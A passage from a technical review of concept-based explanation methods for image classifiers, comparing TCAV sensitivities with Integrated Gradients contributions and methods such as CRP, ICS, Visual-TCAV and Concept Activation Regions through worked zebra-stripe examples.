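| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT's concepts usually identify the right class, but its probability error is almost the same as the random explanation's. One reason they give is that most methods learn concepts from one class at a time. Concepts learned from zebras may describe a photograph of a cat badly, and SURF counts the resulting error in the photograph's zebra score. Someone who only wants to know what matters in photographs of zebras may care less about this error.

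The units may also put CRAFT at a disadvantage. A Sobol index is a share of the variation in a score, so multiplying by it may give numbers of the wrong size even if the index ranks the concepts correctly. CRAFT would still be a poor way to calculate predictions, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that CRAFT found the wrong concepts.

The sparse autoencoder did best here. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's answers differed from the transformer's by 3.67 years on average. ICE and CRAFT could not run on the transformer because its activations can be negative. On a third task, predicting facial attributes, MCD matched 96.6% of the attributes and the autoencoder matched 81.9%.

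As the number of concepts grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. ICE and CRAFT improved only slightly or got worse, and the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE can also account for the full class score by adding a remainder that no concept explains and users cannot interpret.

SURF works only at the final layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. In an earlier layer, even a perfect set of concepts might not predict the score through a simple sum. For the same reason, the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* warns against judging an autoencoder by how well it rebuilds the activations, since a small error in rebuilding them has no fixed effect on the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja did not test ACE. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, ACE's concepts come from mixed_8,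 a layer before the final one.

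## Why can the two calculations give different answers?

Integrated Gradients usually divides a score among pixels, while TCAV works on a layer's activations. When their results differ, the cause could be the choice between pixels and concepts or the calculation itself. Applying both calculations to the same activations separates these two possible causes.

### One layer, two answers

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that the rest of the network turns their activations into this zebra score:

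$$h(a_1, a_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1) + a_2$$

The activation $a_1$ measures stripes and $a_2$ measures the animal's mane, so the CAV for "striped" is (1, 0). More stripes raise the score until $a_1$ reaches 1, then the score levels off. The baseline is zero for both activations, which gives a score of 0.

| Photograph | Activations | Score | Sensitivity to stripes | Contribution of stripes | Contribution of mane |
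|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stripes | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Faint stripes | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No visible stripes | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The clear photograph behaves like the one-input network at $x = 2$. Integrated Gradients credits stripes with 1 of the 1.5 points, while TCAV uses only the gradient at the end of the path, and that gradient is zero. In the photograph with no visible stripes, the TCAV sensitivity is 1, but Integrated Gradients gives stripes no credit because there are none in the photograph.

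Both calculations are correct. They used the same activations, concept and network, so the difference does not come from the pixels.

### The effect on a TCAV score

In a class of 100 zebra photographs, 90 with clear stripes and 10 with faint ones, only the 10 faint ones have a positive sensitivity, so the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.1. Yet stripes contribute an average of 0.95 points to the network's average score of 1.45, or about two-thirds of it. If none of the 100 photographs had visible stripes, the TCAV score would be 1 and the average contribution would be zero.

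A score of 0.1 is misleading here, because people usually read scores near 0 as evidence that a concept counts against the class. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the TCAV formula treats a sensitivity of zero the same as a negative one. Stripes never lower the class score in this network, but a user who saw only the 0.1 would probably conclude that they do.

The result would also be unstable, since in practice no CAV is exactly (1, 0). Suppose one set of random pictures gives a CAV of about (1, 0.02) and another gives (1, −0.02). In the clear photographs, where the gradient is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 0.02 with the first CAV and −0.02 with the second. The sensitivity therefore changes sign in all 90 of these photographs, and the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0.1.

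Collecting more random pictures makes the tilt smaller, but its sign is still random. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variances of a CAV and of each sensitivity are roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all if some images have zero sensitivity. Averaging over many CAVs does make the score steadier. In the zebra example, the average would be about 0.55, which is close to the neutral value even though stripes supply most of the zebra score.

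Schnoor and colleagues replace each photograph's yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. They divide the sensitivity $S$ by $\tau$, the amount by which it typically varies from one CAV to another, and apply the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

$$\text{vote} = \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S}{\tau}\right)$$

The user chooses $\kappa$, which sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity of exactly zero now gives a vote of one half. With $\kappa = 1$ and under the method's statistical assumptions, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

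This removes the false appearance of a negative effect, but the score still doesn't measure a contribution. With a perfect CAV, each clear photograph would count as one half and the class would again score about 0.55. The vote also measures how certain the sign is more than how large the effect is. Doubling a photograph's gradient doubles both $S$ and $\tau$ and leaves the vote unchanged. Some instability also remains. For a concept with no true effect, the vote with $\kappa = 1$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many pictures the user collects. Smaller values of $\kappa$ keep it closer to one half.

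### A linear final layer

In many classifiers, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before it. Leaving out the bias, which cancels when one compares a photograph with a baseline, the score is

$$h(a) = w \cdot a$$

The gradient is $w$ for every photograph. The sensitivity to a concept with CAV $v$ is therefore always $w \cdot v$, and the TCAV score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1.

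To find the contribution, split the activations into a part along the CAV and a part perpendicular to it, $a_\perp$. If $v$ has length 1, the amount along the CAV is $a \cdot v$, and the score becomes

$$w \cdot a = (w \cdot v)(a \cdot v) + w \cdot a_\perp$$

The first term is the sensitivity multiplied by the amount of the concept, which gives the concept's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Only the amount varies between photographs. Integrated Gradients gives the same value because the gradient is constant along the path. For a baseline $a'$ other than zero, the amount is $(a - a') \cdot v$.

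Here are three photographs for $w = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.8, -0.6)$:

| Activations | Score | Sensitivity | Amount of the concept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The TCAV score is 1 because more of the concept would raise the score of all three photographs, and by the same amount. But the concept supplies 4 of the 10 points in one photograph and none of the 10 points in another. In the last photograph its contribution is negative, because the activations contain less of the concept than the baseline does.

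The signs of the two quantities also have different meanings. Reversing the CAV to point from "striped" to "not striped" changes the sign of the sensitivity and changes the TCAV score from 1 to 0. The contribution stays the same because both of its factors, the sensitivity and the amount, change sign. A positive contribution can therefore mean that the concept is present and favours the class, or that it is absent and would have counted against the class. A user also needs the amount to tell which.

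Schrouff and colleagues combine the two calculations in a method called Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which integrates the gradient in the CAV's direction between a baseline and the photograph. They derive a simple formula for the last layer of a two-class network when the baseline has a probability of 0.5:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \cos^2\theta\,(p - 0.5)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability and $\theta$ is the angle between the CAV and the weights. If the angle is 60 degrees and the prediction is 0.9, the concept accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 rise. Because of the square, reversing the CAV does not change the result. The square also makes ICS fragile, since a poorly estimated CAV at a wide angle to the weights can make an important concept look negligible.

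Schrouff and colleagues applied both measures to the class "basketball", using the last layer of the image classifier EfficientNet-B3. The TCAV score was 1 for the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, so it did not distinguish them. Average ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, ahead of the floor and jersey. ACE had ranked jerseys above the ball, but it used TCAV scores on a different network with differently chosen example pictures, so the two rankings do not contradict each other.

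### Concept importance is attribution on concepts

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel and colleagues put this relationship in general terms. Concept extraction describes each photograph's activations as amounts $u$ of a set of concept vectors $V$. The rest of the network, $g$, can then calculate the class score from the amounts:

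$$y = g(uV^{\top})$$

Seen this way, the amounts are the inputs of a small network, just as pixels are the inputs of the whole one. Any attribution method that works on pixels can therefore work on concepts. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the amount of concept $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i} = \nabla g \cdot v_i$$

TCAV's sensitivity is the plain gradient method applied to concepts, so it differs from Integrated Gradients on concepts in the same way that a gradient map differs from an Integrated Gradients heatmap. The choice between pixels and concepts is separate from the choice between sensitivity and contribution, although the original TCAV and Integrated Gradients papers differ in both.

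When the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, most of these methods reduce to one of two formulas. Let $c_i = v_i \cdot w$ be the effect of one unit of concept $i$ on the score.

| Method applied to concepts | What it does | Result for concept $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, as in TCAV | takes the slope at the photograph | $c_i$ |
| SmoothGrad | averages the slope over noisy copies | $c_i$ |
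| Gradient × input | multiplies the slope by the amount | $u_i c_i$ |
| Integrated Gradients | averages the slope along a path from zero | $u_i c_i$ |
| Occlusion | removes one concept at a time | $u_i c_i$ |
| RISE | averages the score over random mixtures that keep the concept | $\tfrac{1}{2} u_i c_i$, plus a number that is the same for every concept |

The paper's appendix has an extra factor of ½ for Integrated Gradients. This must be a mistake, because the attributions would then add up to only half the change in the score, but the factor doesn't affect the ranking.

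Fel and colleagues prove that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible ranking for tests that remove or add concepts one at a time. For example, suppose a photograph contains amounts 4, 0.5 and 0.1 of three concepts whose effects on the score per unit are 1, 3 and 5. Their contributions are 4, 1.5 and 0.5. Removing the first concept lowers the score by 4, so a ranking by contribution correctly puts it first. A ranking by gradient starts with the third concept, whose removal lowers the score by only 0.5.

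But a removal test measures contribution, so TCAV always does worse on it when the two rankings differ. If the test instead added 0.1 of each concept, the score would rise by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the gradient's ranking would be the best one. The proof also covers only how to rank a given list of concepts. It doesn't show whether the right concepts are on the list or how well they reproduce the activations.

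In this layer, the Sobol index that CRAFT uses for a concept is $(u_i c_i)^2$ divided by the sum of these squares over all concepts, because each multiplier changes the score in proportion to $u_i c_i$. The index gives the same ranking as Integrated Gradients if all the contributions are positive. But squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the score by 3 ranks above one that raises it by 2.

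Fel and colleagues measure the amounts of all the concepts together, whereas a TCAV user usually makes one CAV at a time. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that the usual calculations fit each CAV without considering any others. The two approaches can give different answers when concepts overlap. Suppose one concept points along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and the activations and the weights are both (1, 0), giving a score of 1. Measured separately, the concepts contribute 1 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which add up to more than the score. The contributions are 1 and 0 when the concepts are measured together, because the activations consist entirely of the first concept. Two users could therefore report different contributions for the second concept even if both used Integrated Gradients.

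### A single photograph and a class

These methods give a result for each photograph, so Fel and colleagues could compare individual photographs with their class. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the photographs. When the most important concept was piles of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the photographs correctly.

If peel contributes 2 points in 90 photographs out of 100 and nothing in the other 10, its average contribution is 1.8 points. An explanation of one of those 10 photographs would attribute nothing to peel. These results don't conflict, because they describe different things, but it would be wrong to use the class average to explain one of the 10 photographs.

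### A concept the network encodes but does not use

A network can represent a concept in its activations without using it to compute the class score. Suppose that $a_1$ measures orientation, $a_2$ measures colour, and the class score is $a_1$. A linear classifier can predict the colour perfectly from $a_2$, but changing the colour has no effect on the score.

Schnoor and colleagues separate whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats the accuracy of the CAV's classifier as a measure of encoding. The sensitivity is meant to show use. With a perfect colour CAV, the sensitivity and the contribution would both be zero, so the two calculations would agree.

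A small error in the CAV can make the two calculations disagree. If the colour CAV is about (0.02, 1), the sensitivity is 0.02 in every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. For activations of (1, 1), the contribution is about 0.02 out of a class score of 1. If both results are meant to show whether the network uses colour, they conflict, and the contribution is much closer to the truth. Schrouff and colleagues found this kind of error in a network that classified bars by orientation, where TCAV gave significant scores to colour in two of three layers.

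### Two concepts in the same pixels

A heatmap cannot separate features that share pixels. If one network detects red and another detects vertical lines, their heatmaps for a red vertical bar could be identical. Good CAVs for colour and orientation could still distinguish the two networks.

Concepts in the same pixels can also cancel out. Suppose a patch of a photograph with contrast $x$ produces stripe and cage-bar activations of $2x$ each, and the zebra score is the stripe activation minus the cage-bar activation. The score is zero for every value of $x$, so the patch gets no credit in a heatmap. In the later layer, however, stripes contribute +2 and cage bars −2 when $x = 1$, and the score's sensitivity to stripes is 1.

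The heatmap correctly shows that nothing in the patch changes the score. TCAV correctly describes what would happen if only the stripe activation increased, but no change to the patch can increase that activation alone. In general, moving activations along a CAV may not correspond to a natural change in a picture. When Schrouff and colleagues moved activations to the opposite side of a concept's boundary, they could find an input that produced the new activations but looked the same as the original, and the network's prediction was unchanged. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when its path runs through activations that no ordinary photograph would produce.

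### Different layers and baselines

The sensitivity to a concept can differ between two layers even when both represent the concept perfectly. Suppose an early activation $z$ measures stripes, the next layer computes $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, and the class score is $a$. At $z = 0.5$, the ReLU is off. The sensitivity is 0 in the early layer but 1 in the later one, because increasing $a$ directly bypasses the threshold. Slightly more stripes in the picture would not raise the score, so the early layer gives the right answer to that question.

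The contribution of stripes is the same in both layers if the later baseline is the activation that the early baseline produces. With $z = 0$ as the baseline, the contribution is 0 at $z = 0.5$ and 2 at $z = 3$ in either layer. This agreement depends on stripes having only one route to the score. In a real network, concepts mix between layers, and a straight path in one layer usually becomes a curved path in the next. Completeness still fixes the total contribution, but how it is divided can change.

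Contributions also depend on the baseline, whereas TCAV's sensitivities do not. In the clear zebra photograph, stripes contribute 1 relative to a baseline of (0, 0) and nothing relative to (1, 0), because the first baseline has no stripes and the second has just enough.

It can be hard to know what question a baseline represents. Schrouff and colleagues ran several supposedly neutral baselines through their network for bars and recorded the probability it gave to "vertical":

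| Baseline | Probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|
| Black image | 62% |
| White image | 100% |
| Average of the images | 66% |
| Average of the activations, by layer | 1%, 1% and 6% |
| Random noise | 60% on average, but close to 0% or 100% for individual images |

For a vertical bar that the network recognises with near certainty, a white baseline image leaves almost nothing to explain, while a black one leaves 38 percentage points. Using the average image as the baseline leaves 34 points, and using the average activation leaves 94 to 99. Pixel and concept attributions could therefore both use an "average baseline" yet divide very different amounts.

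### What a contribution cannot reveal about sensitivity

An input's contribution does not determine the score's sensitivity to it. For example, a pixel with a positive attribution would not necessarily raise the score if it became brighter. Three functions of a single input show this. Each is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so by completeness Integrated Gradients gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in all three cases.

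| Function | Attribution at $x = 2$ | Slope at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rises to 2 at $x = 1$, then falls to 1 | 1 | −1 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result for methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. These include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. If the possible models are flexible enough, then for any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution, some model has both. No rule for inferring the local behaviour from the attribution can therefore reliably do better than guessing. The plain gradient does show how the model behaves under tiny changes to the input.

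The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the problem is common. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random. For the input and baselines they considered, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

They then tested trained networks on several datasets. For images, they varied individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the change in the output, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, as did the plain gradient and two other local methods. This is a hard test because a single pixel usually has little effect on a photograph's score, and its results are weaker evidence about large regions or concepts.

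The theoretical argument also applies to contributions calculated for concepts in a middle layer, since the layers above can be just as flexible. It does not apply to linear models, which is one advantage of using the final layer, where the rest of the model is linear. If the amounts of the concepts cannot be negative there, as in NMF, a concept's contribution $u_i c_i$ never has the opposite sign to its sensitivity $c_i$.

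TCAV can miss a concept's effect because it represents the concept as a single direction. Suppose a neuron's activation is +1 for light stripes on a dark background, −1 for dark stripes on a light background, and 0 without stripes, and the class score is the absolute value of this activation. Both kinds of stripes add 1 point to the class score. But the class score's sensitivity along the neuron is +1 for the light stripes and −1 for the dark ones, so a class with equal numbers of both gets a TCAV score of 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. No single threshold on this neuron separates striped pictures from the rest, either. Wenkmann and Garreau describe extensions for such cases, including Concept Activation Regions, which represent a concept as a region of the activation space instead of a direction.

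Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to answer that question. In the first example of the zebra score, one could keep the mane at 0.5 and set the stripe activation to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The scores would be 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. These scores show that stripes can add a full point, and that the stripe activation in the clear photograph is already higher than necessary to add it.

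## Can one explanation show both the concept and its place in the image?

In a convolutional network, one explanation can show both the concept and its place in the image. Several methods do this by combining a concept-based calculation with a backward-attribution calculation. Each removes some, but not all, of the reasons why a heatmap and a TCAV score give different results.

The patch of bars that looks like both stripes and a cage is a useful test case. It produces a stripe activation of 2 and a cage-bar activation of 2. Suppose that the same photograph also shows a mane with an activation of 1, and that the network adds the activations for stripes and mane and subtracts the one for cage bars:

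$$\text{zebra score} = 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$$

An ordinary heatmap gives the patch 0, because its two effects cancel, and the mane 1.

### Splitting a heatmap by channel

A convolutional layer contains many filters, and each detects its own pattern anywhere in the image. A filter's activations form a grid called a channel. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) treats each channel as a concept.

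LRP already assigns relevance to every channel on its way down to the pixels. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) pauses at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but the selected channels to zero, and then carries on:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j R_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. The other layers follow the usual LRP rule.

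In the test case, the stripe channel has a relevance of 2, the cage-bar channel −2 and the mane channel 1. Passing these relevances back separately gives three heatmaps, with 2 on the patch, −2 on the patch and 1 on the mane. They add up to the ordinary heatmap because LRP divides relevance in proportions that depend only on the activations and weights. Because LRP also conserves relevance, each heatmap's total is its channel's contribution to the class score, apart from anything the biases absorb.

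Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted body. The ordinary heatmap was brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour or shape mattered. CRP found channels for red spots and black eyes on the head, two channels for dots on the torso, and one for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The red-spot channel also responded to a red streak in the tail. The dotted texture contributed most, which is compatible with the heatmap if the relevance of the dots is spread over a large area, since a large total can then look faint at each pixel.

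CRP can also distinguish channels that respond to similar things. In a VGG-16 network, four channels responded to buttons, and their activations on the same photograph looked alike. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost the opposite. An activation map would have shown buttons in both cases, but not which class they supported.

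Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) make the same point about networks that outline objects, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. In a picture of a horse jumping a hurdle, the most active channels could be those for the rider. Using CRP, the team found that a channel for vertical bars, which it located on the hurdle, contributed to the outline of the horse.

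### Choosing pictures that explain a channel

A heatmap for "channel 187" does not tell anyone what the channel detects. The usual solution is to show the pictures that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead use relevance maximisation, which picks the pictures $x$ with the highest total relevance in the channel for a chosen class:

$$T(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \text{class, channel})$$

The sum covers all positions in the channel, while a variant uses the highest relevance at any single position. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 in one picture but contributes 1 point, and has an activation of 4 in another but contributes 3. The usual method ranks the first picture higher, and relevance maximisation ranks the second higher. CRP then masks everything in each picture except the part that produced the relevance.

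For a photograph of a safe, the pictures that most activated several important channels suggested that these channels detected white strokes. The pictures in which the channels had the most relevance showed that the network used them to detect written characters, in this case a watermark. One of the channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. A channel can therefore have different meanings for different classes, so a label based on one set of pictures may not apply to another class.

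Achtibat and colleagues checked the finding by switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another. The watermark channels helped, but the network did not need them to recognise the safe.

CRP uses the same calculation for concepts and pixels, which removes the disagreement that arises when concepts share pixels. But it keeps LRP's weaknesses. With the basic rule in a ReLU network, a saturated channel still gets no relevance. With the alpha-beta rules below the chosen layer, the heatmaps for two channels could become nearly identical, as Sixt and colleagues' heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel did.

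A user with a particular concept in mind may also find that no single channel represents it. Dreyer and colleagues note that the method could in principle use a direction, such as a CAV, instead of a channel.

### Integrated Gradients along a CAV

Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), the method of Schrouff and colleagues, lets the user choose the concept but does not return to the pixels. For activations $a$, a baseline $a'$ and a CAV $v$ of length 1, it is

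$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big[(a - a') \cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

The first factor is how much more of the concept the photograph has than the baseline. The second is TCAV's sensitivity, averaged along the path from the baseline to the photograph. For the earlier zebra photograph with clear stripes, the first factor is 2 and the second is 0.5, so ICS gives stripes 1 point, as Integrated Gradients did.

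Integrated Gradients is complete because it covers every activation in the layer, but ICS keeps only the part along one CAV. The results for several concepts add up to the full change only if their CAVs are at right angles and together account for all the activations. A user's chosen concepts rarely meet both conditions.

A single concept's ICS can be too large to be a share of the prediction. Suppose that a photograph's activations differ from the baseline by (3, 3) and the average gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The probability rises by 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. A concept with the CAV (1, 0) has an ICS of 1.5, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw values above 1 in practice.

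Besides black, white and neutral baselines, they propose two that depend on the concept. The concept-forgetting baseline removes an amount $\lambda$ of the concept from the photograph's own activations:

$$a' = a - \lambda v$$

The path then runs exactly along the CAV, and ICS reduces to a simple difference, $h(a) - h(a')$. In the photograph with clear stripes, the result depends on how much the user removes:

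| Amount removed | Stripe activation left | Score left | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the amount $\lambda$ is tiny, dividing ICS by $\lambda$ gives TCAV's sensitivity, but if $\lambda$ is large enough to remove all the stripes, ICS gives their full contribution.

The concept-occluding baseline chooses the amount automatically. It moves the activations to the boundary of the linear classifier that produced the CAV, where the classifier cannot tell whether the concept is present:

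$$a' = a - (a \cdot v + b)\,v$$

The number $b$ is the classifier's bias. If the boundary lies at a stripe activation of 0.25, the clear stripes get an ICS of 0.75. The photograph with no visible stripes has a lower stripe activation than this baseline, so its ICS is −0.25 and the absence of stripes counts against "zebra". With a zero baseline, the ICS for that photograph is 0.

ICS removes the conflict between sensitivity and contribution if the baseline is far enough away. It also gives a result for each photograph, which users can average over a class. But it depends on the CAV and the baseline, and, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, it does not locate the concept in the image.

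### Multiplying a concept map by contributions

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) also locate the concept in the image. Like Pahde and colleagues, they use a difference of averages as the CAV. They then average the CAV over all positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ for each channel, so the weights no longer depend on where the stripes were in the example pictures.

This kind of CAV is still usable when some of the concept pictures don't show the concept. If half of them are random pictures, their average moves about halfway towards the random average, so the difference between the two averages becomes about half as long but points the same way. De Santis and colleagues found that adding an equal number of random pictures to the concept pictures changed the results only slightly.

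To locate the concept, Visual-TCAV multiplies each channel $F_i$ by its weight, adds the results and discards negative values:

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big)$$

It rescales this concept map so that 0 is typical of the random pictures and 1 is typical of the concept pictures. The rescaled map, $\hat M$, does not depend on any class. It shows where the network detects stripes, whether or not they affect the zebra score.

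The second ingredient is Integrated Gradients, which De Santis and colleagues apply to the layer's activations with a baseline of zero. They keep only the positive attributions and rescale them to a fixed total. For the class whose score rises most above the baseline, this total is 1. For another class, it is that class's rise as a fraction of the largest one. The concept's attribution is then

$$\text{attribution} = \sum_{\text{positions}} \hat M \sum_i \hat p_i\, \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i$$

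where $\hat p_i$ are the channel weights after setting negative ones to zero and dividing by the largest.

For the patch of bars and the mane, suppose that each concept has its own channel, the concept maps are perfect, and "zebra" is the class whose score rises most. CRP, ICS and Visual-TCAV give these results, with the basic rule for CRP and a zero baseline for the other two:

| Method | Stripes | Cage bars | Mane |
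|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| ICS | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Visual-TCAV | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

Visual-TCAV shows the stripes that an ordinary heatmap hides, but it does not show the evidence from the cage bars, so everything in the photograph would seem to a user to favour "zebra".

The attributions add up to 1 here only because the concepts use separate channels. Suppose instead that two channels have attributions of 0.4 and 0.2 on a zebra's flank. If the channel weights are 1 and 0.25 for "striped" and 0.5 and 1 for "furry", the concepts' attributions are 0.45 and 0.4. These add up to 0.85, although the flank's total attribution is only 0.6. De Santis and colleagues expect this for related concepts such as "car" and "wheel", and warn users not to add the attributions. Because of this overlap, nobody can check whether the chosen concepts cover everything that the network uses.

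The output gives the concept's location and its contribution separately. For a zebra in front of a striped awning, the concept map would mark both the zebra and the awning, but the attribution would be a single number for the whole image. The calculation produces a map of contributions before summing them, and that map would show whether the awning had helped the classification.

### Pews, fur and golf balls

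De Santis and colleagues compared their method with Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient for the class and adds them into one coarse heatmap.

In a picture of a church interior, Integrated Gradients mainly marked the pews, and Grad-CAM marked the pews and, less strongly, the arches. Visual-TCAV also rated pews as more important than arches. It showed that arches were about as important for the classes "vault" and "altar" as for "church", so they did little to distinguish these classes.

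For a bear, Grad-CAM marked the head and feet, while Visual-TCAV gave fur high importance. For a golf ball, the heatmaps mainly marked the ball, but Visual-TCAV also gave some importance to the grass. It gave separate results for the ball's dimples and its round shape, which a single heatmap cannot separate because they occupy the same pixels.

De Santis and colleagues describe fur and grass as concepts that the heatmaps missed. The heatmaps did leave the grass unmarked. The fur is less clear, because the heatmap marked the bear's head and feet, and may have done so because they are furry. In both cases, the only evidence that the concept matters is Visual-TCAV's own score. The pictures show that the methods give different information, but they don't show which method is right.

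A separate test gives the scores some support. De Santis and colleagues gradually removed each concept's direction from the last layer's activations, for 49 concept-class pairs with 200 images each. On ResNet50V2, the average class score during the removal was 14.23 for the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first, 18.37 for the second and 18.87 for the third. The ranking also held on VGG-16, but less consistently on Inception V3. The test used the same channel weights as the method, so it would not reveal if the weights represented the wrong concept.

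The choice of baseline mattered little. Replacing the zero baseline with average activations or random noise changed the attributions by less than 0.03 on average for each network and hardly changed the order of the images.

Averaging attributions over a class gives a global explanation, but its meaning depends on which images are included. For concepts that appear in only some images, such as pews, De Santis and colleagues average only over the images that contain them, so the result measures how much pews matter when they are visible. If only a tenth of a class's photographs show pews, their average contribution across the whole class will be far smaller.

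Visual-TCAV therefore removes the conflicts over location, scope and saturation. It still depends on example pictures and layers, and it cannot show evidence against a class.

### Replacing the direction with a region

All these uses of a CAV assume that a concept has a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) drop this assumption in *Concept Activation Regions*. They use a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large when two sets of activations are close together, to compare a photograph's activations $h$ with $N$ examples that show the concept and $N$ that do not:

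$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \kappa(h, h_n^{-})$$

They call $\rho$ the concept density. It is positive where examples of the concept are more common nearby.

This helps with the neuron whose activation is +1 for light stripes, −1 for dark stripes and 0 without stripes. With one example of each kind of stripe, two pictures without stripes and the kernel $\kappa(h, h') = e^{-(h-h')^2}$, the density is 0.14 at both +1 and −1, and −0.63 at 0, so both kinds of stripes now count as the concept.

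For large sets of examples, a support vector classifier draws the region's boundary more efficiently. The TCAR score is the fraction of a class's images that fall inside the region. To make a pixel map, Crabbé and van der Schaar apply an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients to the density instead of the class score. The map shows which pixels led the network to place the image near examples of the concept.

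Neither the TCAR score nor the pixel map depends on the class score. If a network detects the colour of a bar but classifies the image using only the bar's orientation, "red" can still have a high TCAR score and a clear pixel map. The method doesn't assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction, but it also no longer links the concept to the prediction.

This affects how to interpret the paper's comparison with TCAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked how closely each method's score followed the proportion of a class's examples that people had labelled with the concept.

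| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR is better than TCAV at measuring how often a concept appears in a class. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the class score, and a concept can appear in every image without affecting the score.

On all three datasets, the maps for individual concepts correlated only weakly with ordinary Integrated Gradients maps for the true class (below 0.25 in absolute value). Most concept maps also correlated weakly with each other. One exception was "loop" and "curvature" in handwritten digits (0.71), which is expected because loops are curved. Another was "striped back" and "solid back" in birds. The paper describes this correlation as negative but prints it as 0.86. A negative value would make sense, because the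 same pixels are evidence for one pattern and against the other.

The concept maps explain the concept density, while the ordinary heatmaps explain the class probability, so low correlations between them do not show that either is wrong. They don't show that the concept maps are right either, because random maps would also have low correlations with the heatmaps. The links between related concepts are better evidence that the concept maps contain something meaningful.

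### ConEx

ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, combines a concept map similar to Visual-TCAV's with LRP and finds the concepts automatically. It uses a language model to list visual features of each class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill, and a segmentation model to search the photographs for them. ConEx keeps features that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and also checks how well the features cover the object.

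It builds each CAV from the segments rather than from whole pictures. To avoid the grey filling that ACE uses, it passes a mask through the network and keeps only activations that come from inside the segment. The map for concept $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Map}_k = M_k \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(p_i)\, R_i$$

where $M_k$ is the concept map, $p_i$ is the concept's weight for channel $i$, and $R_i$ is the channel's LRP relevance for the class. Unlike the concept map in Visual-TCAV, this map shows where the concept contributes. In the awning example, it could mark the zebra and leave the awning dark.

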